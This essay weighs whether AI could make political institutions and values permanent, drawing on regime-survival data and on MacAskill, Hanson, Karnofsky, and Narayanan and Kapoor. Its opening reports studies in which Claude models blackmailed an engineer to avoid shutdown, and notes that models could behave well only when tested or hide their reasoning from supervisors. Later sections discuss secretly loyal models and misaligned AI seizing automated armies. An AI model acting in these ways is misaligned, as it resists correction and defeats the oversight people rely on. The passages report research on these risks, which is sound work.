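In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied how to train Claude models to behave better. Earlier models had sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well cut the rate of bad behaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included good reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

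Training on dilemmas that closely resembled the test did not improve the model's results on separate audits, so Anthropic could have mistaken a narrow fix for a general one. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, worked as well on the test and better on a broader assessment. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The benefits of this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

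Kutasov and colleagues warn that a model might memorise the constitution without adopting its values. An examination candidate could similarly recite Zhu Xi's commentaries without believing them.

Other work at Anthropic gives less reason for confidence. In a project on automated alignment research, the company did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive training on other tasks. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Supervisors will therefore learn less from what such a model writes and will have to inspect its internal workings. Finnveden and colleagues' scheme relies on such inspection, because an AI could behave well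 in every test and badly only in situations its testers can't simulate.

### How often companies revise their models' values

AI companies are not yet trying to preserve one set of values exactly. OpenAI first published its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, in May 2024 and had revised it five times by the end of 2025. Anthropic published a list of principles for Claude in May 2023 and replaced it in January 2026 with a much longer constitution that explains the reasons for its rules. Most of these revisions are more like amendments than new constitutions, but they are far more frequent than constitutional amendments in most countries.

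*Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of how language models keep learning after their initial training, describes one way to manage such revisions. The developer trains the model to satisfy current preferences and adds a penalty for departing from behaviour that earlier versions learned. Each generation of developers can reshape the model if the penalty is small, but a large enough penalty would entrench the first generation's choices.

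The storage that MacAskill's scheme requires already exists in a simple form. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. But the promise gives the old models no authority over new ones, and Anthropic can still train each successor on a different constitution.

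## Enforcement and rule by machine agents

An AI that has kept its original values exactly affects a country only if somebody carries out its decisions. Governments have always depended on people for this, and people change their minds, grow old and die. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* lists four things that have ended governments: internal rebellion, the ageing and death of leaders, new technology, and foreign intervention. AI could weaken all four, though the case is strongest for rebellion.

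### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

A ruler needs soldiers who will shoot, officers who will pass on his orders and clerks who will collect his taxes. Any of them may refuse, as soldiers did in Petrograd in 1917, or join a rival.

*New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) lists the 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 and records how those that fell ended. It defines a regime by the rules, often unwritten, that settle who can become leader and who influences policy, so a regime can outlast its leader. When Islamic extremists assassinated Egypt's President Anwar Sadat, for example, Hosni Mubarak took over from within the same ruling group. Only about 45 per cent of leadership changes ended the regime, and more than half of the regimes that fell gave way to another autocracy.

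The median regime lasted 14 years. The median was eight for military regimes and for personalist ones, in which one person controls policy and appointments. Force ended more than 80 per cent of the personalist regimes that fell and more than 60 per cent of those run by a dominant party, whereas military juntas more often negotiated their exit. Geddes and colleagues count foreign invasions as force, along with coups, uprisings and insurgencies, so these figures somewhat overstate the role of rebellion.

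Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018), in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, counted more than 1,900 regimes since 1789, including democracies. The most common endings were coups and changes that the incumbents guided. Their threshold for a new regime is lower than that of Geddes and colleagues, who count the Pahlavi monarchy in Iran as one regime where Djuve, Knutsen and Wig count three.

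### Armies that cannot refuse

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that a dictator with a police force and army of obedient drones and robots would no longer need human supporters who could abandon him. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) applies the same reasoning to people who want to seize power. A head of government could replace officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone inside an AI company could plant a secret loyalty in a model, which might then pass it on to the military systems it helps to build. A small group could also keep the best AI for planning and hacking to itself.

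Personalist rulers have a strong motive to automate their defences. In data from Geddes and colleagues, 69 per cent of those who lost power faced exile, prison or death, compared with 37 per cent of leaders in dominant-party regimes.

Suppose such a regime has a median life of eight years and force causes 80 per cent of endings. If machine soldiers prevented all of those endings and the others continued at the same rate, the median would rise to 40 years, a large increase but far from permanence. The true effect could be larger, because many rulers negotiate or hold elections only when they fear a revolt, and a ruler with a loyal army would have less to fear.

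Still, obedient machines would not stop a ruler who decided to change the regime himself. Regime change guided by incumbents, one of the two most common ways regimes have ended since 1789, would therefore remain possible.

Automation would also make mutinies rarer but more complete. If a thousand human units each have an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing to fire on a crowd, about fifty will refuse, and the ruler's fate depends on whether others join them. If a thousand robot units run the same model, and that model has a 5 per cent chance of refusing, there is a 5 per cent chance that every unit refuses, and otherwise none will.

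The changeover to machines could also endanger the ruler, because officers who see their replacements arriving may move against him while they still command troops.

Whether machine armies entrench a ruler depends largely on whose orders they obey. An army loyal to one man would protect him from both voters and generals. But an army that obeyed whoever won the last election, and refused any order to cancel the next one, would make coups harder while letting voters change the government.

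### Surveillance

Police may not need to shoot at crowds if they can stop people from organising. By 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 staff and perhaps 180,000 informers in a country of 16 million, or roughly one person in sixty. On 9 October that year about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig anyway, and local officials held back the armed units waiting nearby. Soviet leaders did not want to intervene. The regime knew a great deal about its opponents but could no longer count on anyone to suppress them.

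Surveillance by informers seems to do lasting damage. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) compared neighbouring counties across East German district borders, because districts recruited informers at different rates. After reunification, people in the more heavily watched counties trusted each other and the state less, had lower incomes and were more likely to be unemployed. Some of this damage may come from knowing that any colleague or neighbour could be an informer. A state that relied on cameras and software might avoid that part of the damage, and would then have less reason to limit its surveillance.

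In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied facial recognition in China. Local governments bought more of it after unrest in their area. To test whether it reduced unrest, the researchers used the weather, since protests are more likely when it is good. Good weather led to less unrest in places that had already bought more facial recognition than in places that had bought less.

This is decent evidence that facial recognition discourages local protests, but weaker evidence that it can save a regime in a crisis. In November 2022 people in many Chinese cities protested against covid restrictions despite the cameras, and the government dropped most of the restrictions the following month.

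Cost would limit closer surveillance for a while. In 2022, according to Finnveden and colleagues, it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight advanced chips, which together probably had at least as much computing power as a human brain. Using that much computing power to monitor one person around the clock would cost about $87,600 a year. The price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade, which would cut the annual cost to between $15,000 and $300 after ten years.

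They think a dominant power could manage with much less. It would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival army, and from leaving to start a civilisation elsewhere in space.

AI systems would be harder to watch than people. An AI guard might not understand what a more capable system was doing, so the ruler would have to keep the most capable AI under his control and prevent anyone else from building a better one.

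### Persuasion

A ruler would need fewer guards if AI could persuade his subjects to agree with him. In experiments, AI chatbots have matched or beaten people at changing others' minds. But persuasion requires people to listen, and critics with similar AI could respond, so the advantage would go to a ruler who could deny everyone else access to persuasive AI. Even then, making people loyal to a regime for life is much harder than changing their minds about a single question.

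MacAskill expects a future dictator to have a more reliable method. Most of the population might eventually be AI systems, and whoever designed them could choose their preferences. If they all sincerely supported the regime, it would not need to spy on them. He also worries that, even without a dictator, each generation could design the next to share its moral views, which would remove one of the ways those views improve.

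### Leaders who never die

Stalin had a programme of research into extending his own life. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that Stalin would still be in power if it had succeeded, according to Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*. Sandberg, who researches the long-term future, disagrees.

One researcher used data on political leaders to estimate how age affects the risk of losing power. Dictators lasted about 12 years on average, and he found that they would last only about four years longer if they did not age. A new dictator is at high risk because he has many enemies. The risk falls as he gets rid of them and later rises slowly, partly because of age. Few dictators die at home in bed, and most lose power to the people around them.

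Caplan's 80 per cent chance that Stalin would have lasted from 1953 to 2018 implies an average risk of losing power of about 0.3 per cent a year. Monarchs, the most secure autocrats in the data of Geddes and colleagues, lost power at about 5 per cent a year, excluding natural deaths and invasions. Stalin had already killed most of his potential rivals, so he was safer than most rulers, but 80 per cent still looks far too high.

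Sandberg's estimate also assumes that the other dangers stay the same. If risks are constant, an average of 12 years in power corresponds to a risk of 8.3 per cent a year, and 16 years to 6.3 per cent, so ageing accounts for about 2 points:

| What a dictator no longer faces | Average time in power |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing removed | 12 years |
| Ageing | 16 years |
| Everything except ageing | 48 years |
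| Both | No limit |

Ending ageing would therefore matter little for today's dictators but a great deal for one whom loyal machines already protected from coups.

Caplan also argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. This claim is more convincing, and compatible with Sandberg's estimate. Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin three years after Stalin died, and China began to open its economy about two years after Mao Zedong died, yet both Communist parties stayed in power. A leader's natural death appears to be the rarest way for a regime to end in the data of Djuve and colleagues. Leaders' deaths have apparently done more to change regimes' policies than to end the regimes, so ageless leaders might mainly preserve policies.

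In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind, or training a close imitation of it, and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Such a regime might be less stable than it sounds. Finnveden and colleagues point out that human goals are partly selfish, so copies of one person can come into conflict. Each copy of Stalin might want to be in charge. An AI designed to care about the regime rather than itself would be a safer choice.

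### New technology

New inventions have often favoured some values over others. Farming let people live together in larger groups, which suited hierarchy better than equality, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread.

Finnveden and colleagues expect this source of change to disappear eventually, once a society has invented everything that can be invented, which they call technological maturity. It could end earlier if one coalition became dominant, because that coalition could adopt any useful invention itself. In the past, a group's values affected how well it could use a new technology. AI workers could pursue almost any goal equally well, so a small group would be unlikely to defeat a dominant one just because its beliefs suited a new technology.

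That argument requires the coalition to become dominant before an invention upsets its plans. The coalition might also have to give up some technology to stay in control. For example, a government that trusted an old AI model because it had thoroughly tested the model's goals would have to stop anyone from building a better one, and would lose whatever the better model could have discovered.

### Rivals abroad

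Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years before foreign armies destroyed it. Other countries can also destabilise a regime without invading. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism because people in other countries were obviously richer and happier. In 1848 about 20 per cent of the regimes in Djuve and colleagues' data broke down, several of them within weeks of a revolution in France.

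A world government would have no foreign rivals, and AI could help one country to become powerful enough to create one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates this with economies whose growth keeps speeding up. Suppose an economy's size at time *t* is

E(t) = exp(t²)

and one country is a single unit of time ahead of another. The leader's economy is then exp(2*t* + 1) times as large as the follower's, which is about 3 times at the start, 20 times at *t* = 1 and 150 times at *t* = 2. If both economies grew at the same constant rate, the ratio would never change.

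However, the country falling behind would see this coming and might attack while it still had a chance, steal the technology, or join with others against the leader. The formula also assumes that growth can keep accelerating for long enough to give the leader a decisive advantage.

Several countries could instead hold on to their territory indefinitely if defence became much easier than attack. Defence has had the advantage before, in the age of castles and in the trenches of the First World War, but new weapons ended it each time. MacAskill thinks the advantage could last in space, where the enormous distances between star systems might let whoever claimed a system first keep it forever. On Earth, the advantage may be shifting towards attack. Building a swarm of drones is currently much cheaper than defending against one, and MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that one large aircraft hangar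 could hold an insect-sized drone for every person alive.

Countries could also use AI to bind themselves to treaties. Under the kind of treaty MacAskill describes, two governments would design all their military and police AI to obey the agreement, and each would inspect the other's systems to confirm this. In the earlier example of a disputed strip of land, a country gained by attacking once its chance of winning rose above 65 per cent. If its army would refuse to cross the border whatever the odds, the treaty could survive a large shift in power.

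A treaty would be hard to verify because each government would have to tell from an AI's internal workings what the AI would do in a war, and nobody can yet do that reliably. Each government would also need to know that the other side had no secret army running different software, since a single hidden factory could leave the government that kept its word worse off than it would be without a treaty.

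A world government could impose one set of values everywhere. But strong defences, reliable treaties or fixed borders would leave each country free to change its own laws, unless its rulers had also automated their control at home.

### Lock-in escape velocity

If MacAskill is right about "lock-in escape velocity", a government would not have to solve all these problems at once, because it could use each secure period to prepare for one twice as long. He suggests that the founders of the United States might turn out to have done this if the country wins the race to superintelligence and builds their liberal ideas into institutions that AI enforces.

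If the first period lasts ten years and the risk of failure in each period is 10 per cent, about 17 per cent of such governments would last more than 1.3 million years. But more than half would fall within 1,270 years, by the end of the seventh period.

To stay on that path, a government would have to halve its yearly risk each period, from about 1 in 95 in the first to 1 in 49,000 in the tenth and 1 in 6 million in the seventeenth.

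The dictators Sandberg studied at first became less likely to lose power as they removed their rivals, although some of that pattern may arise because weak dictators fall first. Their risk later rose again, and at least one large study of premodern states found that the risk of collapse increased over a state's first two centuries. No known government has kept halving its risk of falling for even a thousand years.

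Machine enforcers would have to avoid introducing any risk that stayed constant. Suppose that, on top of the 10 per cent per period, there is a small fixed chance each year that someone hacks the enforcers or that a hidden flaw turns them against the government:

| Added risk each year | Chance of lasting 1.3 million years |
| --- | --- |
| None | 17% |
| 1 in 10 million | 15% |
| 1 in 1 million | 4.5% |
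| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 3 million |

A 1 in 100,000 risk of collapse each year would hardly matter over a century, but it would almost certainly end a government within a million years.

Finnveden and colleagues name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty about how much control a dominant power would need. A single hack might do worldwide damage in a centralised world but much less in a decentralised one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that hacking can give an attacker control of an automated army's weapons as well as disabling them, which makes it an unusually attractive form of attack. In a human army, a spy who corrupted a general would still have to win over the general's troops.

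A government could reduce the danger of a takeover by requiring two independently designed AI systems to approve any use of force. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being faulty in a given year, both would be faulty in the same year only once in a million years on average. But each year there would be about a 1 in 500 chance that at least one was faulty and could block a legitimate order. The safeguard would therefore make paralysis more likely, which rebels or foreign enemies could exploit.

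Attackers would improve too. A world government could slow them down by restricting research everywhere, but a government with rivals would have to keep developing its own AI, and each new model could be misaligned in ways that tests miss. A 10 per cent risk per period is conceivable for a careful world government that had stopped most technological change, but it seems much too optimistic for one that had to compete.

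Even if the enforcers failed, the future might not become open again. When the tsar's soldiers mutinied, his coercive power broke up, and many groups competed to replace him. A hacker or misaligned AI that captured an automated army could instead take over a working system of surveillance and force, and the AI could use it to entrench goals that no person had chosen.

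## The case that AI speeds institutional change

AI might make some of the old causes of collapse more common, even though automated armies and police could remove others. Shocks could come more often, rivals could adapt faster, and switching away from old arrangements could become easier. AI could also give power to people who gain nothing from the existing rules.

### Calendar time and event time

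An institutional arrangement's half-life in years is a good guide to the future only if the world keeps changing at about the same speed. If upheavals are what end arrangements, it makes more sense to measure their lifespans by how much has happened (event time) than by how many years have passed (calendar time).

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) note in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that many heads of AI companies expect a century's worth of progress within the next few years, a forecast they disagree with. Suppose a century of change fits into ten years, and every risk to a constitution depends on how much happens rather than how much time passes. A constitution would then face ten years' worth of the old risk in each calendar year, and its half-life would fall from 19 years to 1.9.

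Robin Hanson has suggested an even faster pace. In a passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he writes that the world economy now doubles about every fifteen years and may double every few months after a transition sometime in the next few centuries. If the economy doubled every three months and the risk of a constitution ending kept pace with growth, the half-life of a constitution would be about four months.

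But leaders age and terms of office expire by the calendar, however much happens in between. The effect of a tenfold speed-up therefore depends on how much of the risk follows events:

| Share of risk that follows events | Half-life during the speed-up | Chance of surviving ten years of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 19 years | 69% |
| 10% | 10 years | 50% |
| 50% | 3.5 years | 13% |
| All | 1.9 years | 2.6% |

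Nobody has measured that share, and the historical evidence on it is mixed. The average lifespan of constitutions fell from 21 years before the First World War to 12 afterwards, as technological change sped up. But many of the later constitutions belonged to newly independent countries, whose constitutions might have been short-lived in any period. Borders, by contrast, became more stable after 1945, when attempts to conquer whole countries became rare even as the world economy grew faster than ever before.

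The best reply to the event-time argument is that AI could help institutions respond faster too. If good forecasts and quick amendments made each shock only a tenth as likely to bring down a constitution, the half-life would return to 19 years. But some procedures can't be hurried. Norway's parliament could have an amendment drafted in an afternoon, but couldn't pass it until after an election.

### Hanson on competition and rot

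Hanson thinks MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), mixes up two ways values might stop changing. One power might take over the world and forbid any departure from its values, or competition might gradually favour whichever values help their holders survive and spread.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson is sceptical about the takeover. He points out that a being that never dies can still change its values. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, and their values often change greatly. He thinks MacAskill's argument needs something like a single AI that improves so quickly that it far surpasses everyone else, which he considers unlikely.

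Hanson also argues in *Will World Government Rot?*, on Overcoming Bias, that complicated systems tend to decay. Programmers alter software bit by bit to suit new machines and customers. Separate parts come to depend on one another, so each further change becomes harder, and eventually somebody replaces the system with a new one. Legal codes become tangled in a similar way, although rulers occasionally simplify them, as the emperor Justinian did with Roman law. Hanson asks whether a world government would decay too.

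A world government might decay without collapsing. A tangled legal code is harder to change, so it persists longer unless someone replaces it. Inefficient firms disappear largely because better ones take their customers, but a world government would have no competitors. Hanson himself notes that governments without outside rivals are freer to suppress dissent and entrench themselves. A decaying world government could therefore govern badly for a very long time. Even his evidence on firms is mixed, since older firms grow more slowly but seem no more likely to disappear in a given year than young ones.

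MacAskill wants institutions that limit competition between countries, so that people have time to work out which values are best before any become permanent. He acknowledges a "lock-in paradox", in which preventing bad values from being locked in requires locking in some institutions first. Hanson replies that a central body strong enough to limit competition could itself lock in values, and probably sooner than competition would. This objection is a serious problem for MacAskill's proposal, but it supports his view that lock-in is possible.

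### Karnofsky's weak point

Hanson had earlier criticised Holden Karnofsky's claim that advanced AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky replies to Hanson but concedes that no in-depth technical report supports the claim.

Like MacAskill, he expects technology to weaken the effects of death and generational change. He adds that governments could control much more of what happens in their territory and that droughts and other natural events would disrupt societies less. Improvements might also become harder to find, which would give governments less reason to keep making changes.

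Karnofsky accepts that competition between societies is much harder to remove, because a government with complete control at home could still face attack from abroad. He suggests several ways this threat might end. A lead of a few months in AI could amount to several centuries of technological progress, so one power might win outright. The major powers could also divide up the galaxy by treaty, or settlements in space might turn out to be easier to defend than to attack.

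Karnofsky thinks the outcome may still be predictable even if competition continues. The most ambitious, hardest-working and most aggressive digital beings might end up populating most of the galaxy, doing little except competing for resources. This would count as lock-in, defined as a sharp fall in the number of likely long-run outcomes, even though no early ruler had chosen it.

Karnofsky also describes a future of "true dynamism", in which people deliberately protect diversity and even randomness. He argues that this century could matter enormously even if it leads to an open future, because it could be when people prevent a less open one. He thinks that even without any lock-in, this century would still be the last chance to shape the transition to a world no longer run by humans as we know them.

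### Change that nobody chose

Competition can transform a society without anyone wanting the result. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls this an "evolutionary future" and gives the rise of farming as an example. Early farmers ate less well and had more disease than hunter-gatherers. But farming produced more food from the same land, so farmers were more numerous and tended to win conflicts over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die.

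Assadi names three conditions that could stop this kind of competition: a world government, strong coordination between states, or a large advantage for defenders. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50 per cent chance that no world government forms, a 60 per cent chance that states then fail to coordinate, and a 70 per cent chance that defenders also lack the advantage. The chance that all three are missing would be 21 per cent. If competition would certainly prevail without them, the chance of an evolutionary future would be at least 21 per cent.

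Many countries keep practices that seem to put them at a disadvantage, such as restricting nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels. Assadi suggests that technology changes too quickly for competition to eliminate such practices. For example, a way of organising an army may be superseded before it has spread to every country. Rapid change therefore rewards states that adapt, but it also leaves less time for states to converge on one set of institutions.

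If technology stopped advancing, whatever practices were then most advantageous could spread everywhere and stay dominant indefinitely. On this view, AI would make institutions less stable for a while and then much more stable, and competition would determine which ones survived.

### Cheaper switching

Increasing returns kept QWERTY in place because retraining typists was expensive, and old software lasts for a similar reason. Companies and governments often run programs that few people understand and that can take years to replace.

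AI has started to reduce that effort. Most companies keep their source code secret, which is the version of a program that programmers can read and edit. Hobbyists now use AI to reconstruct the source code of commercial games from the finished programs, a task that used to take teams of volunteers years.

Suppose a tax office could save £2 million a year by replacing an old system, but the replacement would cost £50 million. The office would need 25 years to recover the money, so it would probably keep the old system. If AI cut the replacement cost by 80 per cent, to £10 million, the office would recover it in five years.

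Games are an unusually easy case, however, because an AI agent can automatically check the result against the original. Legislators can't run a new pension law or electoral system beside the old one to see whether the outputs match, and they may disagree about what the new one should do.

Reconstructing a program can also extend its life, since a game that once needed an obsolete console can then run on a modern computer. Similarly, a government could use AI to move its old tax rules onto new machines without changing them. Easier switching therefore helps people keep an arrangement as well as replace it, and those who profit from an old rule will still oppose its repeal even when the technical change takes almost no work. This makes easier switching a good reason to expect faster turnover in software and technical standards, but a weak reason to expect it in politics.

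### New political forces

New technology can bring down an established order by giving power to people outside it. Printing helped the Reformation's ideas reach a mass audience. *Why do we need social singularity?* suggests that AI could create new political blocs. An "AI-loyalist" bloc might include AI companies, their employees and everyone else whose income depends on them. People who have lost jobs or independence might form an opposing movement. Such conflicts could begin before AI is powerful enough to transform society, because people act on what they expect it to do.

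Existing rules may also stop working when AI changes the conditions they were written for. An agency that must consider every public comment on a draft regulation can handle 500 letters, but it would need a different procedure if AI systems sent five million.

Past resistance to new machines gives some reason for doubt. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, but neither revolt had much lasting direct effect. *Why do we need social singularity?* replies that many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled and may be better at organising. Hollywood writers, for example, went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on the use of AI.

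New groups don't necessarily keep politics open after they win. AI companies and their allies might overturn the rules that hold them back and then entrench rules that suit them. The most durable new institutions could therefore begin in a period when many old ones fall.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect neither rapid collapse nor rapid entrenchment. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, rather than to a separate species. They add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

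Their argument depends on distinguishing how fast technology advances from how fast institutions change. They separate invention, innovation and diffusion, which a review in Jotwell illustrates with legal research. Building a better language model is invention, turning it into a research tool for lawyers is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool widely is diffusion. Invention can be very fast while diffusion remains slow. An AI company can change how its own researchers work much more easily than a country can change its courts.

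Narayanan and Kapoor have become more explicit about the limits of their position. In a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that their framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by AI that repeatedly improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously but doesn't think any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, Kapoor and colleagues announced a research organisation to study what slows AI's effects on society. They call advanced AI transformative but expect the speed of human and organisational change to determine how fast those effects arrive. They also say existing institutions provide stability but need serious reform.

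Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, criticise writers who treat AGI as able to dissolve any human institution. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026) describes people adopting generative AI in an ordinary way. However, individual adoption is only weak evidence about institutions, because a person can start using a chatbot in a minute, without legislative approval.

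If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the historical half-lives of institutions should remain a reasonable guide for some time. A typical constitution would still have about an even chance of lasting nineteen years, and most states would take decades to automate their armies and civil services, which would give opponents of entrenchment time to organise.

Slow diffusion of AI offers less protection against a small group, however. Transforming an economy requires millions of people and firms to change how they work, but a ruler who wants to secure his position may need only his army, police and a few ministries to adopt AI. If the constitution can't keep up with technology, an ambitious president may also find it easier to replace the constitution than to amend it.

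### Turbulence before settlement

MacAskill accepts that AI could cause enormous upheaval, but his main answer to the sceptics is that a lasting settlement may follow. In his book he compares society to molten glass, which is easy to shape until it cools. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls this pattern of "early plasticity, later rigidity" contentious, along with his claims that society is now fairly plastic and that people can shape its future values.

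Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* makes the same point with a roulette wheel, and MacAskill also makes it with a ball that rolls over hills before coming to rest in a valley. Glass hardens because it loses heat, and a ball stops because it loses energy. To show that society will settle too, MacAskill needs something that would use up the causes of change in the same way.

His best candidate is technological maturity, when nothing is left to invent. He expects the pace to slow before then, as fewer inventions remain. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky argues that rapid growth must end because the galaxy doesn't contain enough atoms to sustain the present rate for another 10,000 years. Growth of 2 per cent a year for that long would multiply the economy by about 10^86, but the galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms. If AI makes growth much faster, society could reach its limits this century.

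But a society can still have revolutions after it stops inventing. Technology advanced very slowly for most of the past five thousand years, yet the typical empire had a half-life of only 150 to 210 years. Mature technology would bring political stability only if it also dealt with rebellion, succession and foreign rivals.

MacAskill thinks that leaders would try to entrench themselves. An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, could produce new weapons and persuasive new ideologies that threatened whoever was in power. Leaders would want surveillance and other controls to protect themselves, and could justify these as protection against real catastrophes. Longer lives would give them more to gain from staying in power. Once they had secured their position for a few years, they would have strong reasons to keep doing so.

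Threatened leaders have always had this motive, and most of them still lost power. A leader's chances after AGI depend on how quickly they can automate their defences compared with how quickly new threats arrive. They might succeed by surviving a short dangerous period.

A faster pace of change could improve a constitution's chances of surviving the whole period. In the earlier case, where half of a constitution's risk of falling depends on events and half on elapsed time, it has a 2.6 per cent chance of surviving a century of change at the old speed. If the same changes happen in ten years, its chance rises to 13 per cent, because there are fewer successions and people age less in that time. More constitutions would fall each year, but more of the original ones would survive to the end of the changes.

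### Upheavals that ended in order

Past upheavals have often led to periods of relative order, though of very different lengths:

| Upheaval | What followed | How long it lasted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China's Warring States period | The Qin dynasty | 15 years |
| The Thirty Years War | The Westphalian religious settlement | About 155 years |
| The American Revolution | The US Constitution | More than 235 years so far, including a civil war |
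| The French Revolution | The First Republic | 12 years |
| The Napoleonic Wars | No general war in Europe | 99 years |
| The Russian Revolution | Communist rule | 74 years |

These are famous cases, and a full list would probably include many more short-lived regimes, but they still show that upheaval can produce an order that lasts for generations.

The Chinese case comes closest to MacAskill's pattern. The wars coincided with a period of philosophical experiment called the hundred schools of thought, as A Happier World recounts in a video based on his book. The state of Qin then conquered its last rival in 221 BC, and its ruler suppressed competing schools and expected his dynasty to last ten thousand generations. Rebels destroyed it within four years of his death. The Han dynasty then kept much of his administrative system but later favoured Confucianism, which he had opposed. His form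 of government lasted far longer than his family or his doctrine, since China had emperors until 1912.

Assadi quotes a more successful prediction by John Adams, who said in 1787 that American institutions "will not wholly wear out for thousands of years". They have lasted for more than two centuries, but largely because later generations kept amending and reinterpreting them, and Adams would barely recognise the country they govern.

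Technical disputes have sometimes ended more decisively. *Why do we need social singularity?* gives the example of Britain's Gauge Act of 1846, which settled a dispute over railway gauges in favour of the one most of the country still uses, though the Great Western Railway ran some broad-gauge trains until 1892. The paper also credits the Union's victory in the Civil War with establishing a standard gauge in the United States, but southern railways kept their own for another 21 years.

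None of these orders gave its founders permanent control over what came next. MacAskill can reply that the founders had no AI to enforce their wishes after they died. That is true, but then his case for a permanent settlement depends on what AI could do and gets little support from how earlier upheavals ended.
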